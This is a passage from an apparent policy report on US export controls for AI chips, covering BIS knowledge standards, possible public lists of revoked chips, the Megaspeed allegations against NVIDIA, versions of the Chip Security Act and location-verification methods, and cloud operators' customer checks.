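BIS suggests collecting a list of the items in each deal by export classification, which identifies a type of product. It does not ask for serial numbers or certificate status, so a careful seller could follow all of this advice and still not know whether an issuer had revoked one of the chips.

The guidance is also poorly suited to second-hand buyers, because it helps a seller judge where chips will go next, and the buyer of a used server needs to know where it has been. A reseller can still use some of the questions to check a dealer, such as when it was incorporated and who owns it. But a respectable dealer may have bought smuggled chips in good faith, in which case nothing about the dealer would reveal the smuggling.

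These recommendations are not binding, but ignoring them could hurt a company in a dispute over what it knew. BIS says a customer's refusal to give an assurance may be a red flag. A company that never asks won't hear a refusal, but if it was already suspicious, BIS could argue that its failure to ask was wilful avoidance.

### Letters from BIS

BIS can also warn a company privately. Its 2024 guidance, which deals mainly with diversion to Russia, describes four kinds of notice:

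- A supplier-list letter names foreign parties that have sent goods to places or users of concern. The recipient should examine any deal with them for red flags.
- A Project Guardian request asks a company to watch for a particular party, or for inquiries about a particular item. BIS asks the company to refuse or suspend such an order and contact its enforcement staff.
- A red-flag letter warns that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company sold it before.
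- An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on its recipient for the transactions it specifies. Ignoring it is a violation like any other unlicensed export.

BIS describes both the Project Guardian request and the red-flag letter as giving "knowledge of high probability that a violation may occur". That wording nearly matches the legal definition of knowledge, so a recipient that keeps selling without resolving the concern will struggle to deny knowledge. BIS expects the recipient to find positive evidence that the customer has stopped breaking the rules, and to keep records of how it reached that conclusion.

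Supplier-list letters are weaker, and their effect is open to some dispute. BIS tells recipients to check whether red flags are present, which implies that a supplier's presence on the list may not itself be a red flag. WilmerHale (2024), a law firm, reads the guidance more strictly and calls the letter a red flag "in and of itself". On that reading, the recipient of a letter listing revoked chips would have to investigate any listed chip it came across.

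### Restricted-party lists

Companies already search public lists of people and organisations before exporting. BIS maintains four, and the US government combines them with lists from other departments in its Consolidated Screening List.

| List | Who is on it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy | Exporters need a licence for the items that the entry specifies |
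| Military End-User List | Organisations that BIS has identified as military users in certain countries | Exporters need a licence for specified items |
| Unverified List | Parties that BIS has been unable to verify | Exporters cannot use licence exceptions, and need a signed statement for goods that require no licence |
| Denied Persons List | People and companies that have lost their export privileges | Others may not take part in the dealings that the denial order forbids |

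The EAR penalise prohibited transactions, but they do not appear to make skipping a search of these lists a violation in itself. An exporter that ships to a respectable customer without searching has broken no rule. An exporter that ships to a listed company without a required licence may well have broken one, even if it searched the lists and misread the result.

In practice, exporters have to search the public lists. According to BIS's comparison of lists and letters, a public listing affects "any person involved in a transaction subject to the EAR", whether or not that person has read it. A company deceived by a false name could argue that it did not act "knowingly" under General Prohibition 5, but one that knew its customer's real name and never looked it up has a much weaker excuse. Searching is easy, because the lists are free and name a limited number of parties.

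Banks face similar pressure even though they never handle the goods. The law firm Davis Polk explains that BIS may infer knowledge when a bank finances a deal despite red flags such as a restricted party's involvement. BIS also recommends that banks check customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia.

One such list comes from the Trade Integrity Project, a website run by the UK-based Open-Source Centre. The list resembles a chip designer's revocation records more closely than the Entity List does, because it has no legal force of its own. BIS "strongly encourages" exporters of the goods concerned to search it and tells them to look closely at any match, but does not require the search.

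### Would a public list of revoked chips create knowledge?

Suppose BIS publishes the serial numbers of smuggled AI chips. A reseller buys one of the chips without searching the list, although a search would have taken a minute. BIS accuses the reseller of buying the chip with knowledge of a violation.

BIS would probably argue that a free and well-known list leaves little excuse for ignorance. Some lawyers already describe public guidance this way. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that the Huawei warning "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". An article on Mondaq, which publishes law-firm alerts, says that the May 2025 documents confer "knowledge" on exporters even though BIS did not issue them as regulations. These are warnings to clients, not court rulings, but they show how seriously companies take such notices.

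BIS's 2024 comparison helps its case a little, because it applies the duty to look for red flags both to recipients of supplier-list letters and to recipients of "other publicly available information". The place of publication could also matter, because US law generally treats publishing a document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as notice to everyone the document affects. A database on a chip designer's website would not have that status.

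The reseller has the better argument, at least if nothing else about the deal was suspicious. A firm can know that a list exists without being aware that a particular chip is on it. The Huawei warning covers whole models, but a firm has to search a list of serial numbers to learn whether it includes a given chip. The rule against self-blinding doesn't clearly help BIS either, because it concerns information that already reaches a firm in the normal course of business. The reseller would have to seek out this information, and under BIS's guidance it has no general duty to do so.

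The probabilities also favour the reseller. If the list named 10,000 chips out of five million in use, a randomly chosen chip would have a one in 500 chance of being on it, which is not a high probability. The chance might be far higher for a used H100 sold at a steep discount by an unknown dealer. But BIS's case would then rest mostly on the discount and the unknown dealer, which are both red flags even without a list.

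Courts have set a demanding test for wilful avoidance in other areas of law. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The case did not concern export rules, but a reseller's lawyers would cite it. Forgetting to check the list, or not knowing it existed, would not meet that test.

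A public list would still change some cases a great deal. A reseller who finds the chip on the list and buys it anyway has knowledge, or something very close to it, if the list gives diversion as the reason. If the reseller notices that export papers are missing and decides not to search the list, its refusal to do such an easy search would be strong evidence of wilful avoidance. A company-wide policy of never searching would be dangerous for the same reason, especially if an internal email showed that the aim was to avoid finding matches.

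This gives resellers a reason not to search the list. A search may reveal something that makes the purchase illegal, but a reseller with no other reason for suspicion can probably buy the same chip lawfully without searching. The ban on self-blinding limits the problem only where BIS can prove that the reseller was avoiding the answer. If companies had no duty to search the list, most of the burden would therefore fall on the most careful ones.

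Private notices make knowledge easier to prove. If BIS sends the reseller a letter naming the serial numbers, BIS can show what the reseller received and when, but whether anyone read the letter may still be in question. GW Thompson Law raises this issue about Unisol, the thermal-camera seller that BIS charged after an outside warning. The charging letter does not say whether Unisol read the warning, and GW Thompson Law doubts that an unread warning should be enough to establish knowledge.

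But a letter affects only the company that receives it. A dealer turned away by one reseller can go to another that has not received one, whereas both resellers can check a public list. If a public list of chips had the legal force of the Entity List, companies would have to obtain a licence for a listed chip or risk a penalty, even if they had not checked the list. BIS would need a new rule to create that licence requirement, because publishing serial numbers would not be enough.

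### What NVIDIA knew about Megaspeed

One of the two largest smuggling allegations concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and shows how hard it can be to establish what a seller knew. The allegations remain unproven. A Justice Department official said on 3 December 2026 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by NVIDIA or its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

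Some of the warning signs were in public records. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed began in 2023, when a Chinese gaming and cloud company called 7Road split off its overseas business. Its director was based in Shanghai. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) says that Megaspeed accounted for nearly two percent of one US company's worldwide data-centre sales in one year. A seller following BIS's May 2025 guidance would have noticed the recent incorporation and the Chinese origins. BIS published that guidance only a month before NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the general advice about red flags was much older.

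A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments gives a timeline of the government's investigation of Megaspeed (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened the investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in person with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

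During this period, Huang publicly denied that there was any evidence of diversion. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, cites Bloomberg reports of such statements from 17 May and 20 November 2025. The May statement came in the same month as the request for records. Such a request would give a company good reason to look harder, though it is not a finding that a customer has broken the law, and Huang may not have known about this one.

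NVIDIA emphasises that the government never formally warned it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter, and that NVIDIA's block was voluntary. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell NVIDIA about its concerns. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, has demanded a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025.

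This is a reasonable defence against part of the accusation. If BIS, with its investigators and intelligence sources, was not sure enough to impose a licence requirement, NVIDIA can say that it was not aware of a high probability of diversion either. But under the EAR, a seller can have knowledge without a warning from BIS. NVIDIA also had its own information, including whatever its staff saw in Megaspeed's data centres.

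Huang described those visits to the Senate committee on 3 December. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), he said NVIDIA's teams went to Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia and reported no evidence to support the diversion claims. Some equipment was still in boxes, waiting for installation. NVIDIA's general counsel halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Huang said he heard about the decision later and could not remember when.

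On this account, NVIDIA did roughly what BIS recommends. It inquired, met resistance that it could not explain, and stopped selling. Whether it should have stopped earlier cannot be determined from the visits, because seeing servers in place reveals little about any that were already gone, and the uninspected boxes might have held anything. NVIDIA also counted far fewer processors at the sites than Bloomberg said Megaspeed had imported.

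Senators from both parties challenged Huang's account. Warren attacked his claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, adding "unless he counted with his eyes closed" (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). She cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Another Republican, Mike Rounds, asked when NVIDIA had told the Commerce Department that it was ending sales, and Huang said he did not know the details.

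Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned Huang privately for 11 hours. Gioino reports that, according to the Republican majority's summary, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. On Thursday he gave senators a reason for ending the sales, and he may have refreshed his memory in between. A gap in the chief executive's knowledge would not show that the company was ignorant, because BIS can attribute to NVIDIA what its lawyers, sales staff and inspectors knew.

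The same principle is why lawmakers have asked about Huang's undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Anything he learned from her about where the chips were going could count as NVIDIA's knowledge. Nothing in his testimony suggests that she told him about diversion.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes that NVIDIA never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them to China or would do so. The legal standard, awareness of a high probability, is lower than belief. A seller might meet it by thinking diversion likely, while hoping that it was not happening and never believing that it was. Huang's statement could therefore be true and still not establish that NVIDIA lacked knowledge.

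Huang accepted that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips to China, but said the leaks were further down the supply chain. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the companies that rent computing power from NVIDIA's customers, Huang answered that "obviously they're not my customers". That describes the difficulty fairly, and BIS's guidance lets a seller rely on its customer's word when there are no red flags, but the answer is weaker for any customer that had already shown red flags.

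Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of NVIDIA chips after NVIDIA stopped selling to it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The chips presumably came through other sellers. Those sellers may have known much less than NVIDIA did, because a company that keeps a private blocklist does not automatically share what it has learned with the rest of the market.

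A duty to check revocation status would not have resolved the case either, because NVIDIA and BIS were still trying to find out whether Megaspeed had diverted any chips. The duty might have helped later, if NVIDIA had revoked the missing chips and a buyer in another country had checked their status.

A seller's knowledge now matters less for new sales in the region, because many of them need a licence and selling without one is a violation even by mistake. The new licence requirement took effect on 19 November 2026 for five more countries (Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers transfers within those countries, so someone selling a used server in Malaysia will often need a licence too. The buyer's liability under General Prohibition 10 still depends on knowledge,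 but it is a red flag for the buyer if the seller cannot produce the licence.

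## What would the Chip Security Act require, and of whom?

The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether an AI chip sent abroad has ended up in China or another prohibited destination. The companies that design, sell and export chips would probably do most of the work. Buyers would not have to look up a chip's history, and the Act would not create an official list of revoked chips. The Act was still a bill in early December 2026, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

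### How the text changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with seven cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, shows line by line the changes proposed to loosen the original. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the defence bill.

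| | S. 1705, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, with no examples | Audits, company certifications, timed replies to trusted servers, or others that Commerce accepts | The same four, with more detailed conditions for company statements |
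| Chips covered | Those in listed export classifications | The same, but Commerce may limit the list to chips marketed for AI data centres | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information of diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Who must supply data for Commerce's record | Licence holders | Licence holders | Almost anyone who makes, sells, guards or exports the chips |
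| Penalties | No clause | No clause | A breach counts as a violation of ECRA |

If S. 1705 had become law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have had to impose location verification by the end of June. With the same enactment date, the June 2026 version would give Commerce until 1 January 2028, but would require a report to Congress by 30 July 2027 and a proposed rule by 28 September. Commerce would then have about three months to take comments and finish the rule, which would also have to settle who must comply.

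The main requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" what the report to Congress recommends, so a Commerce Department that doubted the value of tracking could recommend very little and then write a correspondingly weak rule. It could also waive the requirements altogether, but only if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. The department would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

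S. 1705 had a second stage that worried chip companies. Commerce would have had to study "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. It could then have required such features. The July draft removed both subjects. The June 2026 version keeps a series of later reviews, but they concern "enhancements" to the mechanisms, and Commerce could decide not to require any.

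### What would count as a security mechanism

S. 1705 would have required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms before they left the country. The July draft changed this to "secured by". The new wording fits a human inspection much better, because an inspection can't be built into a chip.

The first listed option is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site. This suits data centres with no outside network connection, but the Super Micro case shows how it can fail, since prosecutors describe replicas that were put in place to be counted.

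The second option is a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. A company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce judges reliable could make the statement. Commerce would have to determine that the American companies and their subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The July draft mentioned only control and operation. Adding disposal is useful because a chip written off as scrap is an obvious candidate for resale.

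The third option is a timed reply, often called a ping. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that "landmark" servers at known places would send signals to chips, and the time each reply took would limit how far the chip could be from the server. GPS is a poor substitute because its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

If a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip that should be across the border in Johor and gets a signed reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 km away. Light travels about 1,200 km in that time, and the signal has to go there and back. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control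 battleground* adds that the method does not reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it is processing.

A fast reply from a genuine chip is therefore good evidence of its location. A slow reply is ambiguous because the network may be busy. No reply could mean that the chip is broken, switched off or being shipped to China. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another device in Johor to reply in the chip's place.

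The change from "location" to "destination of concern" narrows what a mechanism has to detect. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. If a chip approved for Malaysia turned up in Indonesia, a mechanism that verified its location would show the discrepancy. A mechanism that met only the June 2026 standard would not have to detect this unless Commerce had added Indonesia, even if the chip was on its way to China.

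### Which chips

Every version of the Act uses export classifications to define the products it covers, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The June 2026 version also includes related classifications ending in ".z", which are for products classified under another heading, such as encryption, but powerful enough to meet the AI chip limits. "Functionally equivalent" items are also covered, which would make it harder to avoid the rules by slightly redesigning a product.

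The same version excludes central processors, network switches and anything that its maker did not design or market for data centres. The last exclusion protects gamers and the shops that sell to them. It also leaves a gap, because people have linked large numbers of gaming chips to train AI models.

The Chip Security Act would impose no requirements on chips in the United States, so it would not cover an American cloud company buying used servers from an American dealer, wherever the servers had been before. It would cover the export of a new chip to Europe unless Commerce set a lighter requirement, which the amendment allows by letting mechanisms vary by region and company.

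The Act would do little about chips that have already been smuggled. Its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays in the same Chinese data centre would not trigger it. A later sale might, but a smuggler is unlikely to install the required tracker.

### Who would have to act

The central clause instructs Commerce to require that the chips be secured, but it does not specify who must comply. In the June 2026 version, Commerce must ask the public how to define "the categories of persons subject to this requirement", so the regulations would settle that.

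Who would have to do the work depends partly on the mechanism chosen. If chips had to answer a ping, designers such as NVIDIA or AMD would have to do at least some of it, because normally only the designer controls the low-level software that would respond. An exporter could arrange an audit, but only with the data centre's cooperation. A company that fabricates chips designed by someone else, as TSMC does for NVIDIA, would be exempt from the mechanism requirements.

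The June 2026 version of the bill covers transfers "within a foreign country", such as one Malaysian company's sale of its servers to another. Read literally, it would require the chips in such a sale to have a working mechanism for detecting diversion. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a check at the time of a second-hand sale, and a small reseller might find it difficult to arrange. The check would cover whether the chip has the mechanism, but not necessarily how the seller got the chip.

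The power to demand information covers the most parties. Under S. 1705, Commerce could have demanded information only from holders of an export licence or other authorisation. The June 2026 version extends this to anyone "involved in" designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting a chip that is going abroad, or in transferring one under licence. TSMC's exemption does not clearly protect it from these demands, because the exemption concerns mechanisms. A data-centre landlord that guards the building would probably be covered. The list does not include people who only buy, use or rent a chip, though Commerce could argue that a buyer is "involved in" a sale.

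The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, examined the committee's version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It treated the duty to answer Commerce's questions as a new burden on companies that do not need a licence, but expected them to have the information already. CBO estimated that the cost would be below $214 million a year, the level at which federal budget law counts a burden on business as large. The estimate excludes the cost of the security mechanisms for companies that need a licence, because the budget law does not treat licence conditions as mandates.

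### From reporting evidence to reporting silence

S. 1705 would have required licence holders to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. The duty would have applied only once they had such information.

Under the June 2026 version, by contrast, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty for companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also trigger this duty.

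Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chips in a Johor data centre stop responding. Under S. 1705, the exporter could have argued that this was not credible information that the chips were somewhere else. Under the later version, if Commerce used its power, the failure to respond would itself have to be explained or reported. This would help investigators substantially, because when a smuggler unplugs a server, its chips stop responding long before anyone produces a witness or a shipping document.

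It would also produce more false alarms. If 1% of a company's 100,000 chips were offline for innocent reasons during a check, the company would have 1,000 cases to resolve. The allowance for repairs would reduce that number, though a long allowance would give smugglers more time to move the chips.

The June 2026 version lets Commerce decide whether to require reporting, so a rule without any reporting would still comply with the statute. It also no longer lists diversion to the wrong user as a separate ground for reporting. If a Malaysian company quietly passed its servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, a ping would confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia, and this version would not require anyone to report the change of user.

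### How close the bill comes to a revocation check

Each version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Commerce could also verify ownership and location itself. Together with the wider power to demand data, these powers would give the government most of what it needs for a registry that records individual chips by identity.

The bill has no provision for revoking a chip. It would allow Commerce to keep a record of where each chip is and who has it, but would not require this, since every version uses the word "may". An official could compare a chip's entry with the licence, but the bill includes no step for declaring the chip illegitimate and no procedure for an owner to contest such a decision.

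A buyer would not have to consult it either, and might not be able to. The June 2026 version extends ECRA's confidentiality rule to the Act, and under that rule Commerce generally withholds licensing information from the public unless it decides that release is in the national interest. If a reseller in Singapore asked BIS whether eight used H100s were missing from a data centre in Johor, BIS might know the answer but not share it.

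Commerce may approve other mechanisms, but a status check would qualify only if it could show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A clean entry on a revocation list would not show that, because most smuggled chips have probably never been detected. A status check might be acceptable in combination with pings or audits, which the June 2026 version allows. Commerce could also try to create a separate duty under its existing export powers, which the amendment expressly leaves intact.

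Even without a duty to check whether a chip has been revoked, more monitoring would produce more warnings. A failed location check would be a red flag for any reseller who learned of it, but a reseller who didn't would be in much the same position as today.

Companies that the regulations cover could face heavy penalties, because a breach of the Act, or of a rule under it, would count as a violation of ECRA. Even a company that missed a required report through a clerical error could face a civil penalty, though BIS would probably settle for much less than the maximum. CBO expects the Act to expose "very few" additional people and companies to penalties.

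One clause of the Chip Security Act prevents anyone from reading the bill as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip working outside a permitted area. The clause does not forbid companies to install these mechanisms, nor does it remove any power Commerce already has. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, overstates the clause in its reply to critics, *The Chip Security Act*, which says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

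Revoking a chip's certificate would probably not count as a kill switch, because the chip would keep working. An owner might still object that revocation hinders what the chip can do in practice, because customers with confidential workloads would refuse to use it. The bill does not address this objection.

### Feasibility, security and sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

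Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. According to Newsroom America, he said NVIDIA representatives who worked with him on technical questions had told him the company could implement the safeguards. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

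This account is believable, though it is one side's memory of private conversations and comes from a politician who wants the bill to pass. NVIDIA already offers its customers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip is in, and Transformer reports that the company acknowledges its chips can gather the necessary data. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary from May 2026, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated timed replies on NVIDIA H100s. Together, these facts are strong evidence that a basic version would work, but weaker evidence of how well the system would hold up against a smuggler with engineers and money.

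The bill's text has also changed in the critics' favour on this point. Commerce may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and the June 2026 version cannot be read as requiring a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. If pings proved impractical for some sites, audits would remain an option. The CAIS Action Fund emphasises this flexibility and points out that companies, rather than the government, would prove where the chips are.

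Another objection to tracking, made in an article in Tech Policy Press, is that the bill does not reflect the technical realities of how companies build, deploy and move chips. This objection has some force for a used server that has passed through several resellers, because a ping can reveal that the server is in the wrong place only if someone knows where it is supposed to be. The objection is weaker for a large data centre that installs thousands of chips and leaves them there for years.

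The security argument is harder to settle. A ping doesn't require the backdoors, kill switches or spyware that NVIDIA objects to, but any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. Even S. 1705 instructed Commerce to study whether additional mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. The July draft ruled out reading the bill as an instruction to "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which seems to be a concession that a small increase in risk may be unavoidable.

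The commercial objection is that foreign customers may prefer chips that do not report their location. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that sweeping new chip restrictions could weaken American companies and help their Chinese competitors, and he prefers targeted enforcement. His warning covers the whole set of proposals before Congress and fits sales bans better than tracking. A supporter could fairly answer that finding specific missing chips is targeted enforcement.

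Supporters also hope that tracking would increase sales. Both 2025 texts state that better security could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with the mechanisms, but its recommendations would not be binding. CBO expects the immediate effect to be fewer sales, with Commerce refusing more licences.

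### What tracking would cost and what it would achieve

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system of timed replies would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A similar figure in Transformer appears to come from the same research rather than from an independent estimate.

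CSET was more cautious in September 2026, concluding that the United States could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The two descriptions do not necessarily conflict, because CSET has a larger system in mind, in which a certified third party would run the servers and inspectors would visit sites to follow up leads. Visits to data centres across several continents could easily cost more than the software. The government's own costs would be modest in either case. CBO estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

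CSET judged the possible methods on whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and whether inspectors can repeat them. It rated pings and physical inspections highest. Pings were more robust than other electronic location methods, inventory tools, inspections by video and inspections in which the owner posts the chip to an examiner. Pings also become more economical than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

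Two of the mechanisms named in the bill match CSET's preferences, but another, a company's own statement, is only as reliable as the company's controls. CSET nevertheless recommends letting companies choose their method at first, so they can develop and test different systems. BIS could then make the best one compulsory or leave the choice open. The June 2026 version of the bill would allow roughly this sequence. CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, which the bill leaves to the regulations.

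CSET expects tracking to have limited benefits, generating leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. CSET also warns that the methods have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention and reduce their overall value. A ping cannot recover a missing chip or show who is using a chip over the internet. Chinese companies that rent computing power in Malaysia would pass every location check, which is why a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with them.

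A revocation system, though, lacks leads on which chips to revoke. If a location system reported that 200 chips in Johor had stopped responding, and an inspector then confirmed they were missing, the issuer could revoke those 200 identities. This would help the next buyer only if someone published the result and the buyer checked it.

### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported an uncounted voice vote, but the bill's entry on a vote-tracking site, wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The recorded vote is probably correct, because the entry uses the standard wording of an official congressional action, and committees often follow a voice vote with a recorded one later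 the same day. Neither account mentions any opposition.

In June, Huizenga sought a faster route to passage by filing an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members try to attach measures that might not get a vote of their own. The House Rules Committee allowed the House to consider only the amendments printed in the committee's report, and it is unclear whether Huizenga's was among them.

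The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk's account of the bill's technology provisions does not mention chip tracking. Eight days before the House vote, the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the text approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee, because the full Senate still had not passed a version.

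Interest in chip controls rose sharply in November, after the reports about Huang and the Megaspeed executive. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the news made tighter chip laws more likely. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting exports to China, and that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, including the Chip Security Act. White House officials had already given congressional staff comments on possible export measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

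NVIDIA responded with voluntary steps. On 30 November it announced an expansion of its own export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

On 3 December Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thought chip measures could go into the defence bill because President Trump would have to sign almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. His estimate is an informal guess about the whole group of bills, and the odds for any one of them are presumably lower. Political Wire reported the same day that Senator Tim Scott had endorsed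 a group of measures, but the report did not name the Chip Security Act.

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, according to MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls*. The bill has had sponsors from both parties from the start, so a new version seems likely.

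## What must cloud operators check?

US law requires cloud operators to check their customers much more than their chips. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so they must find out who their customers are and who owns them. No US rule requires operators to check whether the chips they buy or run have been revoked. NVIDIA plans to make some foreign operators verify the identity and location of their chips, but this is a company requirement, not a law.

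| What the operator might check | General US law | Conditions on particular operators | NVIDIA's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips it buys | No routine check, but it must look into red flags | Depends on the licence | No published requirement to check a chip's history |
| The chips it already runs | No routine check | Data Center Validated End Users keep inventory logs and report twice a year | Non-US "neoclouds" will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies identity and location |
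| The customers who rent them | Overseas data centres must find out whether they are supplying a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese buyers of certain chips need procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users | Neoclouds reportedly must hand over customer lists before they get chips |

A cloud operator buying servers is in the same legal position as any other buyer, but it can check them more easily. It controls the machines, so it could have every chip attested on the day it installs the servers. A reseller can't easily do that while the servers are still in their boxes.

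### Why renting escaped export law

Export controls were designed for items that move between countries. Shipping a server from Texas to Malaysia is an export, but when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to that server, it stays in Malaysia and the engineer receives only the results of the computation. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could run it but not download it.

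The gap became much more important in November 2023, when BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the company was located. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy a server without a licence, but it could rent the same server from a nearby data centre. BIS restated the licence requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

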